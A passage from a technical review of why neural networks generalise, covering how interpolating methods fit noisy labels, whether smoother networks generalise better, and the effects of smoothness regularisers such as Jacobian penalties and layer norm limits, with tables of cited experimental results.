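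They also study a method without sharp spikes, which extends joining the dots to several inputs. It divides the space into simplices (triangles for two inputs, tetrahedra for three) with training examples at the corners. The function is linear inside each simplex, so its value is a weighted average of the corner labels. If one corner has a wrong label, the prediction is wrong only where that corner has more than half the weight. With d inputs, that region is 1/2^d of the simplex's volume.

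At 20 per cent label noise, a simplex in many dimensions usually has several corners with wrong labels. The table gives the resulting error, measured against the true labels, for simplices small enough that all the corners have the same true class.

| Number of inputs | Nearest neighbour | Joining the dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 1.6% |

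With many input variables, each prediction averages many labels, so the wrong ones rarely outweigh the correct ones. But the amount of data needed to make the simplices small grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

Fitting wrong labels can do harm even when the spikes around them take up negligible volume. As data accumulate, wrong labels appear in every part of the input space, so every input eventually has a misclassified point very close to it. Random noise will almost never move an input to that point, but an attacker might find it. Belkin and colleagues suggest this as one source of adversarial examples.

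Linear regression can fit noisy labels with little harm in a similar way, although its predictions have no spikes. Suppose each input has a few strong coordinates that carry the pattern and D weak, random ones, scaled so that the weak part has length 1. The weak parts of two examples are almost at right angles, with an inner product of about 1/√D. The minimum-norm fit can absorb the noise in each label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak part to the weights. Because a new input barely overlaps with these additions, n of them together change its prediction by only about √(n/D) times the noise. With 100 examples and a million weak coordinates, that is 1 per cent of the noise. Bartlett and colleagues published the theory in 2020. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that it guarantees harmless fitting most reliably when the number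 of coordinates grows faster than the number of examples.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues object that in practice the number of input variables is fixed while the data set grows. They classify methods by their error on new data as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

| Overfitting | Error with unlimited data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Weighted neighbours, with k growing |
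| Tempered | Above the best possible, but better than guessing | Nearest neighbour, joining the dots |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing or, for numerical labels, infinite | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

Changing a single setting can make a method's overfitting benign, tempered or catastrophic. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study a weighted vote over all the training examples, not only the nearest k, with weights r^(−β), where r is the distance to each example. If β equals the number of inputs d, overfitting is benign. If β is larger than d, the nearest few examples determine every prediction, so each wrong label affects a large region around it but nothing further away. Overfitting is then tempered, with an error roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels. If β is smaller than d,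 distant examples are so numerous that they outweigh the local ones, and the method can miss the true pattern even when almost all the labels are right. Barzilai and colleagues call this catastrophic because the error doesn't shrink with the noise, even if it remains better than guessing.

### ReLU networks with one input

*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) proves that when a shallow ReLU network with one input fits noisy data exactly with the smallest possible weights, overfitting is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error. The inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the labels are numbers with added noise. The penalty on weight size includes the biases but leaves out a linear term.

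Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would be tempered under both. The minimum-norm fit causes trouble where it overshoots those lines, which it can do between two neighbouring points if the slope changes in the same direction at both. In the earlier four-point example, with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, the fit was a V that dipped to −0.5. If the outer inputs move to 0.99 and 2.01, the lines on either side become a hundred times as steep and the V dips to −50.

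With random inputs, some neighbours will be close enough together to make the fit spike. For a spike to be h times as tall as the noise, the gaps on both sides must be about h times smaller than the gap in the middle, and the probability of this is roughly 1/h². Such a spike adds about h to the absolute error, so tall spikes are too rare to matter by that measure. But it adds about h² to the squared error, which offsets the 1/h² probability, so the average squared error keeps growing as larger data sets produce taller spikes. If the inputs are evenly spaced, spikes can at most double the height of the fit, and overfitting is tempered under both measures.

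In classification only the sign of the output matters, so a taller spike does no more damage. Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting in classification is tempered for networks of any width with one input variable, provided they fit all the labels. In their setting, the true class is the same everywhere and a share p of the labels are flipped. Gradient flow on the logistic loss leads towards solutions of the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. At any point that satisfies this problem's conditions for an optimum, even if it is not one, the error against the true labels lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. If the point is a local minimum, the error is proportional to p, as it is for the nearest-neighbour rule.

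### From tempered to benign

Kornowski and colleagues also prove that the same kind of network overfits benignly when its inputs have enough dimensions. The inputs must be spread evenly over a sphere, and the number of dimensions must exceed roughly the square of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. The share of wrong labels must be below some constant, and training must reach a solution whose weights are nearly the smallest possible. The error measured against true labels then falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

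The mechanism resembles the one in linear regression. The network's bias terms push the output towards the common class for every input, and weights along directions specific to the mislabelled examples override that push at those examples. In high dimensions, a new input is nearly at right angles to all of these directions, so they barely affect its output. But if such a network has two hidden units and no bias terms, fitting even one wrong label makes it misclassify at least half of all inputs.

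For 500 examples, the square is 250,000 inputs, but in experiments the change came with far fewer. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks on 500 and 2,000 examples with varying numbers of inputs. As the inputs increased, the error fell gradually from a level proportional to the noise to near zero, although it stayed well above zero when almost half the labels were wrong. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units or adding a layer made little difference.

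Image data sets are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs per image and 50,000 training images, so the number of inputs is far below the square of the number of images, 2.5 billion. Photographs are also not spread evenly over a sphere. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) notes that all the proofs of benign overfitting it reviews require more inputs than training examples.

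### Adding spikes by design

When the number of input variables is fixed, a function can fit wrong labels without harm only if it has large derivatives, as Haas and colleagues showed for kernel methods. Their theorem measures roughness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to a chosen order. Suppose a function's training error is a fixed fraction below the noise level, and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest needed for an exact fit. Its error on new data then stays above the best possible by an amount proportional to the noise variance, however much training data there is. This happens because the function changes too slowly near the wrong labels it fits. Around a fixed share of the n training points, it stays wrong over a volume of about 1/n, and these volumes add up to a constant, as they do for the nearest-neighbour rule.

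*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a wider family of norms and losses, and shows how the lower bound on the error shrinks as the function is allowed to be rougher. With three inputs and a norm based on squared derivatives up to second order, doubling the allowed norm divides the bound by 64. A moderately rougher function might therefore avoid most of the harm, though a lower bound can't show that it does.

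Haas and colleagues construct a kernel that supplies the necessary roughness. They add to an ordinary smooth kernel k a second kernel s, multiplied by a small number ρ, where s equals 1 at distance zero and drops to almost nothing a tiny distance away. The exact fit with the smallest norm is then approximately

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + ρ Σ αᵢ s(x, xᵢ)

with the coefficients α chosen to solve (K + ρI)α = y, where K contains the values of k between training points and y the labels. The first sum is ordinary kernel regression with a penalty of strength ρ, which smooths over the noise. At a training point, the second sum adds ραᵢ, exactly the part of the label that the first sum left unfitted. Everywhere else it is almost zero.

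They prove that this fit is benign for any fixed number of inputs d if, as the number of examples n grows, ρ shrinks slowly and the spikes become narrower than about n^(−2/d). Neighbouring points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. With 1,000 examples in a unit square, the gaps are about 0.03 and the spikes must be narrower than about 0.001. With a suitable smooth part, the error falls at nearly the best possible rate.

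A network can do the same with a modified activation function. Using the correspondence between very wide networks and kernels, Haas and colleagues arrive at approximately

relu(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4)

The ripple is barely visible on a graph, but its slope reaches 1.4, steeper than the ReLU. The ripples of many hidden units add up to a spike at a training point and cancel elsewhere.

Haas and colleagues trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 points from a circle with noisy labels, where the true function was one of the two coordinates. The ordinary ReLU network's test error rose as it fitted the noise. The rippled network fitted all 15 labels and stayed close to the best possible test error. Removing the sine term from its activation function after training, without changing any weights, left a smooth curve close to the true function. This is a small demonstration in a setting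 chosen to resemble kernel regression, and they say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks or data.

### What image classifiers do

Standard networks have no such ripple, and Mallinar and colleagues found that they overfit in a tempered way. They trained wide ResNets to fit noisy labels on a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and vehicles. As the training set grew, the error on true labels levelled off above zero, at roughly the share of labels that had been flipped. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points, as it would with the nearest-neighbour rule.

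Most of this harm arises late in training. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets to distinguish two kinds of digit. When they stopped training at the best moment, the networks came close to zero error even with many wrong labels, but they hadn't yet fitted the noise. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that earlier work gives no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining noise stops doing harm.

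Tempered overfitting agrees well with the wide regions that Gamba and colleagues, and Somepalli and colleagues, measured around mislabelled images in large image classifiers. One would expect it if each wrong label determined the prediction for about as many new images as a correct one. But total test error doesn't show where the errors are, and some could lie far from any mislabelled image.

A wide region around a wrong label need not cause many errors, either. When a function interpolates linearly between the corners of a simplex in 20 dimensions, the region around a single wrong corner reaches halfway to every other corner but fills only about a millionth of the volume. If photographs varied in enough independent directions, a network could be smooth around its wrong labels and still predict almost every new image correctly. The slope of about one suggests that the ResNets don't benefit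 much from this effect, perhaps because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

A direct test would be to train the same network with and without flipped labels and check whether the additional errors fall on test images that resemble the mislabelled training images. Repeating this with more data would show whether the network fits wrong labels with ever narrower spikes or gives them wide regions. The share of test images misclassified because of wrong labels should shrink towards zero in the first case and level off in the second. The result may also depend on the architecture, as it did when Gu and colleagues examined the neighbours of mislabelled images.

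## Do smoother networks generalise better?

Among image classifiers that fit the same training set perfectly, those with smaller slopes at test images usually generalise better. Part of this correlation comes from differences in the networks' confidence and output size. Theorems give reason to expect the link, but their bounds are far too loose to test it on real networks. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a list of bits contains an even number of ones, a network that has learned the rule can have larger slopes than one that has only memorised examples.

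### Thousands of perfect fits

In 2018 Novak and colleagues trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions and five optimisers. They then kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. This ruled out failure to fit the training images as a reason for poor performance on new ones.

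One study averaged the Jacobian norm of each network's class probabilities over the test images. Networks with a smaller average norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and this held on all four data sets tested. The number of weights would have been a poor guide, since the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one able to fit the data.

Their other measure, the number of hidden units that switch on or off as an image shifts sideways, did not track the generalisation gap across the whole collection of networks. Larger networks have more units that can switch, so the count mostly reflected network size.

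Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. The generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm were both lower with true labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without it, and with training on small batches than on the full data set at every step. Both were also lower with ReLU than with HardSigmoid, an activation that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is constant on either side. The count of switching units usually moved in the same direction, except in the comparison of batch sizes.

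These comparisons are not equally informative. Random labels change the task, and almost any function that fits them has to vary more between similar images. The full-batch networks differed in both batch size and optimiser, because they were trained with L-BFGS. With augmentation, few networks reached perfect training accuracy, but Novak and colleagues checked that test accuracy had risen, so the smaller generalisation gap was not just due to a worse fit.

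### Confident mistakes

The Jacobian norm at a single test image can be a very poor guide to whether that image is classified correctly. Novak and colleagues found that most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but so were some with norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

Confidence explains this, because it flattens the class probabilities even where the logits are steep, whether the confident answer is right or wrong.

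The same effect may inflate the correlation across networks. A network with low confidence on many test images will have a high average norm and get many of those images wrong, even if its logits are no steeper than another network's. The weaker results for logit slopes fit this explanation. But the count of switching units doesn't depend on confidence, and it followed the gap in three of the four paired comparisons, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

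### The size of the outputs

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran extended the comparison to convolutional networks, including VGGs and ResNets. They added random noise to test images and measured how much the average of the logits varied. In one comparison of networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of this sensitivity and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

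In a separate comparison of two VGGs and two ResNets, they tested four measures:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm of the class probabilities | 0.12 |
| Jacobian norm of the logits | 0.41 |
| Noise sensitivity of the class probabilities | 0.38 |
| Noise sensitivity of the logits | 0.65 |

Here the logits did better than the probabilities, the reverse of the 2018 result. One likely reason is that Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted cross-entropy loss, which depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the loss on misclassified images roughly ten times as large. It also multiplies the sensitivity by 100, because the sensitivity is a variance.

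Forouzesh and colleagues derive, using what they call crude approximations, that test loss should grow as the square root of sensitivity. But rescaling a single network's outputs produces the same relationship without changing any predicted class, so the correlation of 0.97 between sensitivity and test loss is weaker evidence that smoother networks generalise better. They also measure the sensitivity of the average of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes this average but not the class probabilities, so its sensitivity can be informative only if it rises and falls with the sensitivity of the differences between logits.

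Their regression experiment is less open to this objection because the outputs had to match real values. They trained fully connected networks to predict Boston house prices, and the networks that were less sensitive to noise again had lower test error.

Sensitivity measured before training also predicted test loss after training, provided the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution. For such networks, sensitivity grows as (H/2)^M, where H is the width and M the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, increasing the width from 100 to 500 units per layer makes sensitivity 125 times as large. An untrained network has learned nothing about the data, so the architecture and the scale of the initial weights probably influence both sensitivity and test loss.

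### Why theory expects a link

If a function is smooth, two nearby inputs with the same label should have similar losses, so low error on the training examples should carry over to new examples close to them. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Divide all possible examples into K cells before seeing the training set. Suppose that whenever a new example shares a cell with a training example, their losses differ by at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

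generalisation gap ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples and M is now the largest possible loss. The square root allows for the chance that new examples fall into the cells in different proportions from the training examples.

A smoother function needs fewer cells for the same ε, because each cell can be larger. For example, a problem might have one input between 0 and 1, two possible labels, 10,000 examples and a loss of at most 1. If the loss changes at a rate of at most 1 as the input moves, the best choice of cells gives a bound of about 0.12, ignoring the δ term. If the rate can reach 10, the bound is about 0.27.

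For a classifier, we can use the input margin, which is the distance from a training input to the nearest decision boundary. If every training input has a margin of at least γ, cells no wider than γ give ε = 0. If a classifier kept a fixed margin as data accumulated, its generalisation gap would therefore shrink to zero. The smallest margin of a network that fits noisy labels must shrink, because the network's gap on equally noisy data never falls below the noise rate.

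*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) connects the margin to the input Jacobian. A larger gap between the scores or a gentler slope nearby guarantees a wider margin. A network of any depth or width then has a generalisation guarantee if its slopes around the training inputs are small enough compared with the gaps between its scores.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the amount of data grows. The stronger form in the bound is not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may not come from a robust algorithm.

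### Slope compared with margin

A slope says little about generalisation until we compare it with the scores, because rescaling the outputs changes both without moving the decision boundary.

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. They used the product of the layer norms as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. Both this product and the difference between test and training error were larger with random labels. But the product kept growing during training after the difference in error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the output margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes) removed this growth.

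Their theorem uses the same ratio. Up to constants and logarithms, and a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin at most γ) + ℓR / (γ√n)

where ℓ is the typical length of an input and R is the layer product multiplied by a correction for how the weights are spread within each layer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a bound without the layer norms would not be valid. One could enlarge the last layer until every margin was huge, and the bound would approach zero although no prediction had changed.

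### How loose the bounds are

With 50,000 training images, the square root in Xu and Mannor's bound falls below 0.1 only if there are fewer than about 360 cells. Dividing each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image into just two ranges gives 2^3072 cells. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) gives the potentially huge number of cells as the reason robustness bounds are generally not tight. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) uses the training data to reduce the bound's dependence on the number of cells.

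Assuming that images lie on a manifold of dimension k helps, but the bound that Sokolić and colleagues derive still grows as γ^(−k/2) as the margin γ shrinks. Consider a very generous case with ten classes and a margin so wide that a single ball of radius γ covers all the data. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would then take about 44,000 examples if k is 5 and about 1.5 trillion if k is 30.

The margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues avoids counting cells, but it contains the layer product. For an eight-layer network like AlexNet, the correction in R is at least 8^1.5, or about 23. The last term would fall to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 only if the output margin were about as large as the layer product times the length of an image. A network without bias terms can reach that margin only if every layer stretches the image by close to the layer's maximum factor.

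### Ranking networks by their bounds

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this for more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and dropout (switching off random units during training). The combinations gave 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 to about the same loss. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000 networks.

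Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as their gaps, and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound based on the layer product | −0.54 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Parameter sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 |

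The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the results and takes the square root.

With a score of −0.54, the layer-product bound ranked about 77 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Depth explains much of this, because the layer product tends to grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalisation gaps. But the correlation was also negative for each of the other six settings. The result is stronger evidence against the layer product than against smoothness, because none of the norms Jiang and colleagues tabulate is a slope measured at real images.

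Even a strong correlation between smoothness and a small generalisation gap might be misleading. Changing a training setting could make the function smoother and thereby reduce the gap, or it could cause both changes separately, with smoothness having no effect of its own. Comparing networks that differ in only one setting, as Jiang and colleagues do for part of their analysis, removes the influence of the other settings but can't distinguish between these two cases. The 2018 paired comparisons have the same limitation, since a smaller batch, for instance, might improve generalisation for some other reason and also lower the slopes. Gamba and colleagues' corrupted-label tests are more informative, because smoothness kept increasing with width in classes where accuracy did not.

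### Measures that change when the predictions don't

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile: they respond strongly to training details that barely affect test error. They trained ResNet-50s on FashionMNIST with increasing amounts of data. Under gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as data increased. Under Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With Adam's learning rate cut to a tenth, it was between 100,000 and a million. Test error was similar throughout.

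The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100 per cent, rising with Adam and slowly falling with momentum. Zhang and Louis prove that for some networks, two different training schedules lead to identical predictions at every step, although measures based on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude. Slopes with respect to the input would be the same under both schedules, because identical functions have identical slopes. But Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman found that logit slopes keep growing throughout training, and that test error follows their rate of growth more closely than the slopes themselves.

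A more recent comparison also favours measuring the function instead of the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four measures of parameter sharpness with four of complexity. It counted how often a network with lower sharpness and lower complexity than another still had the larger generalisation gap. The overall size of the logits on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average logit, was a more reliable complexity measure than the weight norm, the path norm or the layer product. Logit size does not measure how fast the outputs change, so this is not a direct test of smoothness. For some groups of networks, every combination explained the gap poorly.

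Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between explaining generalisation and improving it. Penalising large weights often improves test performance, yet rescaling a ReLU network can greatly change the size of its weights without changing its predictions. Penalising a quantity can therefore be worthwhile even if that quantity is a poor guide to which trained networks generalise better.

### Two networks with the same training history

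Training data can't reveal what a network does at a new input unless we assume something about its behaviour between points. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove this even for someone who can observe the whole of training. Starting from any network f with smooth activations, they define another:

g(x; θ) = f(x; θ) + ψ(x) φ(θ)

Here ψ is a bump function that has zero value and zero slope at every training input but is nonzero at a chosen new input. The function φ depends only on the weights and differs in value between the start and end of training. On the training inputs, f and g have the same outputs and the same derivatives with respect to the weights, so gradient descent changes their weights identically. Their losses match at every step, but their predictions at the new input change by different amounts over training.

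Litman and Guo conclude that smoothness is necessary for predicting test behaviour. They go on to prove that if the data lie on a manifold of dimension d and the network has m bounded derivatives, the part of its test behaviour that the training outputs leave undetermined shrinks as

n^(−(m/d − 1/2))

Ten times as much data reduces it tenfold when d = 2 and m = 3, but only by about a fifth when d = 30 and m = 18. The result doesn't cover ReLU networks, which have no derivative at their kinks.

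The construction of g shows that some assumption about new inputs is necessary. Smoothness is one candidate. Another is that the answer follows a particular rule, even if that rule gives very different answers for neighbouring inputs.

### When the right function is steep

Novak and colleagues think smoothness correlated with generalisation in their image classification experiments because a small change to a picture rarely changes what it shows. They warn against assuming the same correlation for tasks such as weather forecasting, where small changes to the input may matter more.

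Parity is an extreme case in which the smoothest fit gives the wrong answer. The input is a list of ten bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Suppose a network trains on all but one of the 1,024 possible inputs. Changing any bit reverses the label, so the missing input's ten nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. If we fill the gap by minimising the sum of squared differences between the labels of neighbouring inputs, the missing input gets the average of its neighbours' labels, which is wrong whichever input we leave out.

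A ReLU network with ten hidden units can compute the parity of ten bits by adding them up and zigzagging between 1 and −1 as the sum increases. Its steepest slope is 2√10, or about 6.3. A function that only memorises can consist of cones of height 1 or −1, one on each training input, that fall to zero half a unit away. It fits every training label with a steepest slope of 2 and outputs 0 at every unseen input. Adding cones at the unseen inputs would keep the steepest slope at 2 whether their labels were right or wrong, so a preference for a small Lipschitz constant would give no reason to choose the right labels.

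Modular addition has the same property. In one version of the task, the network adds two numbers between 0 and 96 and gives the remainder after dividing by 97. Experimenters often encode each number as a list of 96 zeros and a single one, whose position identifies the number. The nearest neighbours of any input are then the 192 inputs that share one of its two numbers, and none of them has the same answer as that input. If the encoding instead places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, adding numbers means adding angles, and nearby inputs have nearby answers. Whether a target is smooth therefore depends partly on how the inputs are encoded.

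## Does making a network smoother on purpose improve it?

Smoother image classifiers tend to generalise better, but smoothness may not be the cause. Making networks smoother on purpose is a more direct test. Penalising the slope makes classifiers harder to fool and can help when training data are scarce. With plenty of data, the effect on accuracy is usually small and sometimes negative. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of its examples, improves accuracy more, but smaller slopes explain only part of the gain.

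Luo groups the methods by whether they act on the weights, gradients, activation functions, margins between classes or architecture. The experiments below mostly involve penalties on gradients, limits on weights and changes to the training data.

### Noise added to the inputs

A simple way to smooth a network is to add fresh random noise to each training input and keep its label. Bishop worked out the effect in 1995 with a Taylor expansion, which *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) restates. If the noise ε is small,

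f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient of the output at x and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every coordinate. Subtracting the label y, squaring, and averaging over the noise gives

average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. Terms with a single factor of ε disappear because the noise averages to zero, while (g·ε)² averages to σ²‖g‖². The last term is the error multiplied by the curvature, so it vanishes once the network fits the label. What remains is the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared gradient. For a network with one output, averaging this penalty over the training set gives σ² times the geometric complexity.

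*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) shows that adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs of a network with random, fixed hidden units has the same effect as a weighted penalty on the squared output weights.

In the five-point example, where only the label at 2 is wrong, the tent and the spike of half-width 0.05 both have zero training loss. When noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to the inputs, the average loss is 0.004 for the tent and 0.148 for the spike, because most noisy copies of the input 2 land outside the spike. Input noise therefore rules out narrow spikes, even though they are the least harmful way to fit a wrong label.

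Under noise, the function with the lowest average loss is a weighted average of the labels, in which nearby training points count most. Here it stays close to 1 from about 1.5 to 2.5 and drops to 0 on either side. It is almost flat at the training points, but between them its slope reaches 25, far steeper than the tent. Penalising slopes at the training points can therefore increase the Lipschitz constant if the network is flexible enough.

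Adding small amounts of noise to real training images does little for accuracy. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (*mixup*, 2017) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with two strengths of weight decay. At the strength that worked better for ordinary training, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered test error from 5.18 to 5.04 per cent, but increasing the standard deviation to 0.2 raised the error to 7.24 per cent.

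### Penalising the Jacobian

Instead of adding noise, one can add the squared slope to the loss directly. Drucker and LeCun did this in the early 1990s with double backpropagation, which penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the slopes of the logits instead, which confidence doesn't flatten:

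total loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖²_F

Here J is the input Jacobian of the logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead estimate ‖J‖²_F with a single pass. They choose a random vector v of length 1 in the space of the C class scores and compute the gradient of v·f(x). The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by C, equals ‖J‖²_F on average. With ten classes, a single estimate can be off by more than its own size, but averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the typical error to at most about 12 per cent if the images' errors are independent. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to about twice as long for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

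They compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout on small convolutional networks. The slopes in the table are Frobenius norms at test images, for networks trained on all the data.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST slope | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 30 images per class | CIFAR-10 accuracy, all images | CIFAR-10 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 26.6% | 76.8% | 115 |
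| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 26.6% | 77.8% | 29 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 31.4% | 80.7% | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 30.0% | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 33.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the Jacobian penalty made the network almost 30 times smoother but slightly less accurate. Dropout made it 60 per cent steeper and produced the best accuracy. So a smaller slope was neither sufficient nor necessary for better accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues had chosen the penalty's weight, λ, on MNIST and didn't retune it for CIFAR-10, so a weaker penalty might have avoided the drop in accuracy.

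With only 30 training images per class, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and the best result came from combining it with weight decay and dropout. This gain is consistent with smoothness making up for a lack of examples, although dropout alone raised accuracy more. On MNIST with one image per class, the penalty made no clear difference.

Other experiments found a gain when training on the full dataset. Dherin and colleagues penalised geometric complexity directly, which is effectively the same method. They reported that test accuracy rose as the penalty got stronger, for a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Whether the penalty helps probably depends on its strength and on what other regularisation the network has.

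The evidence on robustness is stronger. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty protected networks against random noise better than weight decay or dropout. Against deliberate attacks, it worked better than a mild form of adversarial training, in which the network also trains on attacked images. The penalty could typically double the size of the change needed to fool a network, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In a single set of runs on ImageNet, it improved resistance to attacks but not to random noise.

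Smoothness can explain much of this, because for a given gap between the scores, a gentler slope puts the decision boundary further away. But a network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its logits, which doesn't move the boundary. If the gaps had stayed the same, slopes 30 times smaller would have made the distances to the boundary about 30 times larger. Robustness improved much less than that, which suggests that a large part of the drop in slope came from smaller logits.

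### Limiting each layer

Penalties at the training points don't limit slopes elsewhere. Limiting the operator norm of every layer does, because the product of these norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, rescale any layer that exceeds a limit λ after each training step:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ)

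A layer within the limit stays as it is. The operation adds only a few per cent to the training time. Gouk and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the norm. The table gives test accuracy for the operator norm, the one used so far in this report, on an older architecture (VGG19) and a newer one (a wide ResNet).

| Network | CIFAR-10, no limit | CIFAR-10, limit | CIFAR-100, no limit | CIFAR-100, limit |
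|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 90.5% | 93.3% | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| Wide ResNet with batch normalisation | 95.3% | 95.6% | 78.3% | 79.0% |

The limit helped in every case, but the gains were large only for VGG19 with batch normalisation. For the wide ResNet, they were about the same as those from dropout.

It's hard to credit these gains to a small Lipschitz constant. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, Gouk and colleagues chose a limit of 4 per layer, which over 19 layers only guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion. The limited layers had much smaller norms than layers in unrestricted networks, but nobody measured the slopes of the functions themselves. The limits could also have improved training. With batch normalisation, for example, changing the scale of the weights changes the effective learning rate.

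On ten data sets of numerical measurements, Gouk and colleagues limited a different norm, based on the largest change in any single coordinate. Used alone, the limit significantly raised accuracy on two data sets and lowered it on two. Combining it with batch normalisation gave the highest accuracy on seven of the ten, but the combination's average rank was not significantly better than that of batch normalisation alone.

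Penalising the layer norms instead of limiting them worked less well. On VGG19, the penalty reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.4 to 87.3 per cent.

### Regularisers with other aims

Many standard training methods make networks smoother even though their designers had other aims. Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 while varying one method at a time. It fell with stronger weight decay, stronger penalties on layer norms or on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, higher learning rates, and smaller batches. In the learning-rate and batch-size experiments, every network reached zero training loss, and those with lower geometric complexity had higher test accuracy.

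Weight decay tends to make a network smoother because smaller weights usually mean smaller slopes. Learning rate and batch size probably affect smoothness through the link between weight gradients and input gradients described earlier.

Geometric complexity also fell as label noise increased. Khromov and Singh found the opposite at low noise levels, perhaps because their networks trained long enough to fit the wrong labels.

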